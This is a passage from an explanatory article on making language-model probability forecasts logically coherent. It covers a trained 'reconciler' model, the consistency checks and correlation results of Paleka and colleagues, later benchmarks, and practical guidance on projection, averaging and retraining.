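Projection ignores the reasons behind each forecast. In the election example, one forecast might be based on recent polls and the other on a general impression of the economy, and a reader who saw both explanations could judge which forecast to trust. Yuan and colleagues trained a language model to make this judgment.

GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025, made the original forecasts on questions from ForecastBench. It could search for news published before each question's release date, but not on prediction-market sites. It gave a probability and a short explanation, with reasons for and against.

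For each question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a cluster of linked questions. These could include the question's negation, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a chain of events in which each implies the next. The clusters averaged about seven questions, including the original, and GPT-5.1 forecast each question separately.

A language model then judged whether the links were correct. It approved 1,580 of 1,581 negations, 1,562 of 1,587 chains and 369 of 404 sets of alternatives. The researchers checked 50 approved clusters of each kind by hand and found no mistakes, so with 95% confidence the error rate for each kind is below 5.8%.

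The model they trained, which may be called the reconciler, was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open-weight model. It read all the questions, forecasts and explanations in a cluster and produced a new probability for each question. Training minimised the sum of three penalties with almost equal weights:

- the Brier score on the original questions
- the squared change from GPT-5.1's forecasts
- the size of any remaining contradictions

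The training questions dated from March 2025 to February 2026. The test questions dated from May to July 2026, after the release of both models. The test had 243 market questions and 1,344 dataset questions, and the two groups counted equally.

The Brier score on the original questions fell from 0.152 to 0.138, an improvement of 9.3%. The squared gaps fell by 89% for negations and 90% for sets of alternatives, and violations in chains fell by 83%. The next table compares the reconciler with other repairs. Negative figures are improvements, and the middle column combines negations and sets of alternatives.

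| Method | Brier score | Totals that should be 1 | Chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained reconciler | −9.32% | −86% | −83% |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 forecasts | −6.57% | −42% | −53% |
| Projection | −2.79% | −100% | −100% |
| Platt scaling | +1.68% | +28% | +5% |
| GPT-5.1, told to obey the rules | +3.98% | −100% | −100% |

In the last method, GPT-5.1 received the questions, its earlier forecasts and the rules those forecasts had to satisfy, but not the explanations. This removed every contradiction but made the forecasts less accurate. When GPT-5.1 received the same material as the reconciler, including the explanations, its Brier score improved by 5.8%, but most of the contradictions remained.

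Platt scaling increased the squared gap on negations by 61%, because it pushes incoherent pairs further apart. It reduced the gap on sets of alternatives by 5%.

### What produced the improvement

Yuan and colleagues also trained versions of the reconciler without some of its parts.

| Version | Brier score | Totals that should be 1 | Chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reconciler | −9.32% | −86% | −83% |
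| No penalty for contradictions | −9.69% | −52% | −37% |
| Ten forecasts of one question instead of linked questions | −8.88% | −58% | −50% |
| No explanations | −2.67% | −82% | −79% |

The explanations account for most of the gain in accuracy. The linked questions and the penalty for contradictions made the forecasts much more coherent, but removing either had no statistically significant effect on the Brier score. The full reconciler was not significantly more accurate than the average of ten forecasts either. The experiment therefore shows that a model can become more coherent without losing accuracy, but it is much weaker evidence that resolving contradictions caused the gain in accuracy.

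The published figures also show why projection helped so little. GPT-5.1's Brier score was 0.152 on the original questions and 0.176 on their negations. Projecting each pair gives both statements the same squared error, which is the average of the two old errors minus a quarter of the squared gap. The squared gap averaged 0.047, so the projected score is about 0.164 − 0.012 = 0.152. Before rounding, it is 0.1524, compared with 0.1517 for the original questions alone. Projecting only these pairs would have improved the score across both statements but made the score on the original questions very slightly worse, because it mixes in the less accurate forecasts for the negations. Projection's 2.79% gain must have come mainly from the other links.

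The statistical tests are probably too optimistic, because many questions in the dataset differ only in their resolution dates, and the tests treat them as separate. The reconciler's forecasts are also not fully coherent, since the typical gap between a pair's total and 1 fell from about 0.22 to about 0.07 rather than to zero.

The method handles negations, sets of alternatives and nested events, but not conjunctions in general. A chain of nested events can express the rule that "A and B" is no more probable than A, but not the lower limit on a conjunction, which depends on the confidences in both A and B. The same gains may therefore not appear on conjunctions.

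### Does coherence go with accuracy?

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested whether more coherent forecasters are also more accurate, using models of that year, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 and o1-mini. If they are, a tester could compare models on questions about 2030 without waiting for the answers.

They used ten checks. These included both limits on a conjunction, the product rule for two and three events, and the law of total probability. They measured each violation by the profit that a bettor could guarantee, as in a Dutch book, but against a market maker that changes its prices as the bettor trades. For a statement with confidence p and its negation with confidence r, the profit is

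−2 ln(√(p(1 − r)) + √((1 − p)r))

For confidences of 0.5 and 0.6, this measure is about 0.01, the level at which Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed. For 0.89 and 0.01, whose sum is also 0.1 away from 1, it is about 0.057. The measure gives a higher value to the same gap near 0 or 1, where the gap represents a larger difference in odds.

The next table shows the correlation between a forecaster's average violation and its Brier score. A positive correlation means that less coherent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

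| Check | Market questions | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Product rule, two events | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Product rule, three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Limits on a conjunction | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Total probability | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten checks | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The checks on conjunctions and conditional probabilities were the most informative, while the negation results pointed in opposite directions on the two sets of questions. A second measure, which compares each gap with the noise expected from a coherent forecaster, gave higher correlations for all ten checks together (0.85 and 0.66).

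The comparison covers at most 15 forecasters, several of which are the same model with different prompts. With 14 forecasters, an observed correlation of 0.60 is compatible with a true correlation from about 0.1 to 0.9. Better models may also just be better at both tasks. Paleka and colleagues point out that error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge test, correlated with the Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38. Coherence on all ten checks, as scored by the profit measure, was only slightly more informative than the MMLU error rates.

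Potash found in 2026 that each model's incoherent answers were less accurate than its own coherent ones, so the results do not depend on comparing better models with worse ones.

### Forcing coherence does not ensure accuracy

Paleka and colleagues also built a forecaster that repairs its own answers. For each question, it generated linked questions, asked GPT-4o mini for all the probabilities, and replaced them with the coherent probabilities that a bettor would use to guarantee the largest profit. For unconditional statements, this replacement is projection with the log-score distance. The forecaster could repeat the repair up to four times.

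| Four rounds of repair using | Failed checks of that kind | Failed conjunction checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | – | 20% | 0.185 |
| Negations | 43% → 9% | 65% | 0.201 |
| Paraphrases | 27% → 3% | 12% | 0.175 |
| Total probability | 27% → 20% | 5% | 0.173 |

Repairing negations made the forecasts less accurate and more than tripled the failures on conjunctions. The projection theorem does not rule this out, because the repaired questions belonged to separate linked sets and the Brier score covered only the original questions.

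Repairing negations can make the confidence in a conjunction incoherent. Suppose a model gives 0.6 to A and 0.5 to "A and B", which is coherent, but also gives 0.6 to not-A and 0.3 to the negation of "A and B". Projecting each pair separately lowers A to 0.5 and raises "A and B" to 0.6, so the conjunction is now more probable than one of its parts. Projecting all four confidences together would have avoided this.

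The other two repairs improved the Brier score, but Paleka and colleagues conclude that the method did not reliably make forecasts more accurate or improve results on checks it had not used. Part of the gain may come from averaging several answers. The method also needs 49 model calls per question for one round using all ten checks, and each further round multiplies that number by 49.

### Later tests

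*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trains a model to forecast and then tests its coherence. It compares Qwen3-8B with OpenForecaster-8B, a version trained by reinforcement learning, on the long-range questions that Paleka and colleagues published. The figures it reports are average guaranteed profits.

| Check | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
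| Limits on a conjunction | 0.016 | 0.004 | −75% |
| Entailment | 0.010 | 0.003 | −67% |
| Paraphrase | 0.030 | 0.020 | −33% |
| P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B) | 0.033 | 0.025 | −25% |
| Negation | 0.043 | 0.063 | +46% |

Learning to forecast may have taught the model more about how events are related. But the results would show the same pattern if training had made the model's answers more alike and mostly low. For example, a model that answered 0.3 to every question would pass the first four checks perfectly and fail only on negation. Comparing the spread of the model's answers before and after training would help distinguish between these explanations.

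*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which describes the forecasting benchmark Prophet Arena, reports that most tested models did very well on two checks, one for mutually exclusive outcomes and one for chains in which each outcome implies the next. Both checks compare possible outcomes of the same event. Contradictions may be more common between answers to questions that users ask separately, as in the tests by Yuan and colleagues.

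### Choosing a repair

Before repairing the confidences, the tester should confirm that the statements are logically linked. "The chief executive is dismissed in 2027" seems to imply "the chief executive leaves in 2027", but a dismissal announced in December might take effect in January. If the first statement is judged by the date of the announcement and the second by the date of departure, the first can be true and the second false. Projection then loses its guarantee, because the outcomes may lie outside the set that the tester treated as coherent.

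The next step is to average repeated answers, which reduces the random part of the gap. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, averaging ten forecasts improved accuracy more than projection did, although it took ten times as much computation as a single forecast. Averaging reduced the squared gap by 76% for negations but only 21% for sets of alternatives.

Projection suits a tester who will use all the linked confidences together, for example to divide a budget among rival outcomes. It takes little computation and can be done before any outcomes are known. If past results show that some of the confidences are more reliable, the tester can give those more weight. In the election example, giving the first forecast three times the weight of the second moves both to 0.425 instead of 0.45. The guarantee then covers the weighted sum of squared errors. Putting nearly all the weight on one forecast keeps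 it almost unchanged, so projection can barely improve it.

Retraining is worthwhile for someone who often asks the same kind of question and has hundreds of past outcomes. Coherence should not be the only target, because a model can satisfy many checks by always answering 0.5. Collin Burns and colleagues met this problem when training probes to read a model's beliefs from its internal states. As Hess and Levine explain, the Burns method penalises a probe if its probabilities for a statement and its negation do not add up to 1, and again if neither is close to 0. Yuan and colleagues avoid the problem by also training on outcomes. In either case, the tester should keep some kinds of link out of training, since a repair for negations can damage conjunctions.

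If only one of the linked confidences matters and nothing shows which is wrong, reporting the conflict is better than hiding it. In the election example, the tester could report that the model gave 0.40 to a win by at least 1%, but its answer about the 5% margin implies at least 0.50. Someone who would act the same way at either figure can do so without resolving the conflict. Anyone else should read the model's reasons for both forecasts or look for more evidence before relying on either.
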